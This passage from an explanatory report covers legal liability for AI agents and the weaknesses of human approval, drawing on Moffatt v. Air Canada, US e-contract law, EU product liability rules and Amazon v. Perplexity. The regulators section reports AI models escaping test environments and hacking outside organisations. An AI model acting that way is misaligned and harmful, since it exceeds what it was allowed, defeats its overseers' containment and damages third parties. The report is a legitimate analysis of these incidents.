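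Approval can become routine as well. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the main weaknesses of systems that depend on human review, but give no measurements of it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request get little practice in refusing one. Li and colleagues point to an older version of this problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leave them the hardest cases.

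On long tasks, the risk of leaving an error in place depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Li and colleagues model a task with 100 units of work, each at least 95% likely to be right if the earlier ones were. They place a check after every 13 units, for a total of eight. If each check corrects 99% of the faulty work that reaches it, the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. They chose 99% only as an illustration. In the same formula, a rate of 90% raises the upper limit to 33%, and 50% raises it to 89%.

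A deployer can measure how often its employees catch errors by mixing deliberately wrong requests into the approval queue, with the payment step disconnected for those requests. If employees catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 56% and 94%, so a useful estimate needs a few hundred planted errors. These should resemble real errors, including those that look correct on the screen. If employees miss most of the planted errors, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the approval step.

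## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm?

A business is generally liable to its customers for what its agent tells them and does in its name. The law is much less clear about harm to people who have no contract with the business, and about how the companies behind an agent should divide the loss. Courts have decided few cases about agents, so most answers come from older rules on contracts, negligence and defective products.

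### What a business owes its customers

If the refund agent pays the wrong Mei Davis, the shop still owes the right one $300, because it promised her a refund and hasn't paid it. She doesn't have to prove that the shop was careless or explain how the agent picked the other customer. The shop can usually reclaim the money from that customer, if collecting it is worth the effort.

Claims over wrong information are harder to win, because the customer must show that they relied on it and lost money. The best-known example is the Air Canada chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36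 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the discount.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, a wrong or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

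The ruling has little formal authority. It comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in the mailing-list post *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a superficial analysis. An employee represented Air Canada, which didn't explain why it shouldn't be liable or supply the contract terms it relied on. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care but didn't consider how much testing would have been enough. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of software the chatbot was, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT came out.

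The result is still unsurprising. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A better-prepared airline might have won on its contract terms, but probably not by arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Contracts made by software

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A shop therefore can't escape a sale merely because no employee approved it.

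The word "agent" is misleading here because in ordinary agency law it means a person who acts for someone else and may exceed the authority they were given. The official comments on the 1999 Act treat the program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is normally responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the Act's definition of an agent.

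The Act's rule for mistakes protects only individuals. A customer who accidentally orders ten bottles from a shop's agent can cancel if the agent gave her no chance to correct the order. She must tell the shop promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A shop whose agent offers a $300 coffee machine for $3 can't use this rule. It must rely on ordinary contract law, which is more likely to help if the customer knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake.

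### Can a company blame the agent's autonomy?

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature added the section through *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The rule therefore covers the model's developer, a harness vendor that modifies the model and the shop that runs the agent.

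The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence without making anyone automatically liable. A claimant must still prove negligence or another legal ground, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

A company can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it can still make the similar argument that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

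### Negligence when nobody foresaw the act

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes a foreseeable kind of harm to someone it had a duty to protect. Courts in common-law countries such as the US and England generally don't require that the exact way the harm happened was foreseeable. This foreseeability test resembles Thompson's standard for officials.

A well-known American test of reasonable care, the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

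B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the shop's agent makes 30 wrong refunds a day, averaging $60, for a daily loss of $1,800. An automatic check of customer numbers costs $100 a day and prevents half of these errors, saving $900. Leaving it out would probably be negligent. Having employees review all 3,000 requests takes 50 hours, which costs $1,250 at $25 an hour. If they catch 60% of the errors, the review saves only $1,080, so the shop could reasonably do without it.

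Judges and juries rarely have such exact figures, and a deployer that has never measured its agent's error rate can't supply them. The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is difficult because agent failures are hard to trace.

In many countries, negligence law also rarely compensates a stranger for a purely financial loss. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, which helps explain why *Moffatt* was decided on that ground. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly tells a marketplace that a small supplier is a fraud, and the supplier loses a week's sales. The supplier may need another legal ground, such as defamation, even if the shop was plainly careless.

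### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier for people to claim compensation without proving carelessness. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Disputes may therefore arise over which directive applies to an agent released before the change but updated frequently.

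Each EU country must pass its own law to put the Directive into effect. By September 2026, three of the 27 had done so and twelve more had drafts, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026). LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists the three as Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim normally can't sue a company under the Directive itself, because directives bind governments.

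The new rules expressly treat software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after its release and how other products likely to be used with it may affect it. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.

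Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This probably won't excuse ordinary agent errors, because developers already know that models make unpredictable mistakes, and the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what one company knew. Countries may also keep rules that remove this defence, or introduce them for some kinds of product.

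#### How a claimant proves a defect

Suppose an agent that runs a family's heating turns it off in January, and burst pipes cause €8,000 of damage. The family normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's trace, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

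The manufacturer might instead hand over thousands of pages that the family can't interpret. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. Claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that difficulty, according to an explanatory passage in the Directive cited by DataGuidance. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

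A disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the manufacturer never recorded the agent's tool calls, the order may produce nothing useful, and it is unclear whether a court would treat missing logs as a refusal to disclose.

#### Which losses the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies these limits to some examples, assuming a defective agent caused each loss.

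| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes in a family home | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes | Destruction of data not used for work |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes | Personal injury |
| A refund paid to the wrong customer | No | Purely financial loss |
| A company's deleted production database | No | The claimant is a company and the data are professional |
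| An unfair rejection of a loan | No | Not a listed kind of damage |

The Directive would therefore not help with the wrong refund, and probably not with a loss like the Replit deletion. It will matter more as agents control cars, household equipment and medical devices. For most of today's office and customer-service agents, contracts and national negligence law are more important than the Directive.

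The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Liability for the losses in the bottom half of the table therefore depends on rules that differ by country.

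### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm but doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent would normally fall outside this group.

Providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically. The design must also let the people overseeing a system understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties would address some of the worst problems with human approval, such as a supervisor who has no power to refuse.

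The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay may weaken compensation claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Until the high-risk duties apply, a claimant can't rely on a breach of them to have a defect presumed.

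### How contracts and insurance move the loss

When several companies are liable for the same damage under the Product Liability Directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, without working out how the developer, harness vendor and tool provider should divide the loss. A contract can't limit that claim, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce it. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law.

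A deployer may count as a manufacturer. The Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available or puts it into service. Most teams interviewed in the builder survey wrote their own harnesses, so some deployers may be manufacturers of their agents without realising it.

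Between companies, the contract usually matters more than fault. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Suppose the shop pays a model developer $60,000 a year, and a fault in the model sends a thousand $300 refunds to the wrong people. Even if the developer accepts all the blame, it owes the shop at most $60,000 of the $300,000 loss. The supplier of a $5,000 look-up tool might owe only $5,000 if a change to the tool caused the same loss. A large deployer can negotiate higher caps, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

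The Directive also allows a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product to agree not to seek repayment from that company, if the company was a small enterprise when it released the software. This helps start-ups sell components to large firms but leaves the large firm with the whole loss.

Insurance may not cover the deployer's losses. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a wrong refund needs separate cover for professional or technology errors. Insurers can also exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. A deployer with such an exclusion could owe its customers the full loss, recover a small part from its suppliers and get nothing from its insurer. Some insurers now sell separate policies for AI errors. A deployer should check whether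 its existing cover is enough before it lets an agent spend money.

### When two companies' agents make a deal

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent orders 10,000 bottles from a supplier's sales agent instead of 1,000. The 1999 Act allows the two programs to form a contract, but it gives a right to cancel only to individuals who make a mistake themselves. The shop would have to rely on the general law of mistake, where the outcome often depends on what the other side knew.

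That test is hard to apply when no person took part in the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known and intended, and upheld the trades. That approach worked because the program followed fixed rules, including a price the programmer had set for times when market data was missing. The developers of a language model don't choose the prices it offers, and the employee who wrote the agent's prompt may never have considered the situation.

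A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 would instead prevent a company from relying on an action by another company's automated system if it knew, or should have known, that the other company couldn't reasonably have expected the action. The supplier could then keep the order for 10,000 bottles only if the order looked normal. The model law has no force until a country adopts it, so for now companies whose agents trade with each other would do better to agree on order limits and a cancellation period in advance.

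### Does an agent have its user's permission?

An agent may also act for its user on a website whose owner doesn't want it there. The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon for a customer. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and objected that the assistant didn't identify itself.

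Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a district judge barred Perplexity from using its agents on Amazon's systems. The judge relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

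The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the customer, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. In the earlier Facebook case, the court had assumed access without discussing it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

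Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the ruling may give developers some protection. But the court decided only who, on the evidence so far, was likely to have accessed Amazon's computers. It didn't decide whether a customer can give an agent permission that the website refuses, or whether Perplexity could owe compensation for the assistant's mistakes. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

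Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also reports that Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents break conditions Amazon's customers have accepted.

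The change of strategy could hurt customers, because if the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer may also be the one who breaks its terms by sending an agent. Amazon has sued Perplexity, but a website would not need to go to court to close the accounts of people who use agents.

### What regulators are doing

In the most serious current cases, agents attacked other organisations' systems without anyone having sent them there. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

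The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October and is preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Since 2 August, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly sales.

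It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems reasonable for a test whose effects reached other companies, but no court has ruled on it.

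A fine wouldn't compensate the companies that the agents hacked. Those companies would have to bring their own claims, and anti-hacking law may be hard to apply. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an agent can't be the intruder because it isn't a person, and a developer's employees may not have intended any intrusion. Negligence looks more promising, since the victims could argue that a developer testing a model's hacking skills should foresee that the model might escape and contain it.

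### Strict liability, negligence or legal personhood?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The main argument for this rule is that the company profits from the agent and can reduce the risk, while the victim can do neither. The victim also doesn't need to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its developer can't fully explain. Because the company pays for every loss, it has a reason both to use the agent carefully and to use it less often in risky work.

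However, strict liability can discourage the use of a safer system. Suppose a hospital's staff wrongly send home 20 patients in 10,000, and courts find negligence in half of these cases. An agent makes the same mistake with 15 patients in 10,000. If the hospital is strictly liable only for the agent's errors, it pays 15 patients instead of 10, even though five fewer were harmed. Applying strict liability to staff errors as well would remove this distortion but would be a much larger change to the law.

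Negligence avoids the problem because a careful company doesn't pay. It also adapts as technology improves, since a precaution that was impractical last year may be expected this year. But victims bear the losses that reasonable care doesn't prevent, and they have to prove carelessness using records the company holds. The expert evidence needed to show that a model was badly tested would cost more than a claim for a few hundred dollars could recover.

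Legal personhood, which companies already have, would let victims sue the agent itself. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the Commission consider this for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. An agent with its own insurance or fund could pay victims without a long dispute among its developer, vendor and deployer. But an agent has only the money others give it. A deployer could put $10,000 in the fund, let the agent handle millions in payments and not be liable for losses above $10,000. Requiring enough insurance would prevent that, but the law could require the deployer to buy the same insurance without making the agent a person.

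Strict liability makes most sense for injuries to people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle it controls. They can't negotiate a contract or check the agent's record beforehand. Negligence and contract law better suit business customers, who can compare suppliers, demand logs and agree in advance on who pays. Consumers fall in between, since they choose a shop but not its agent, and their losses are often too small to justify a lawsuit. A simple right to have the shop correct the mistake may help them more than any rule about fault.
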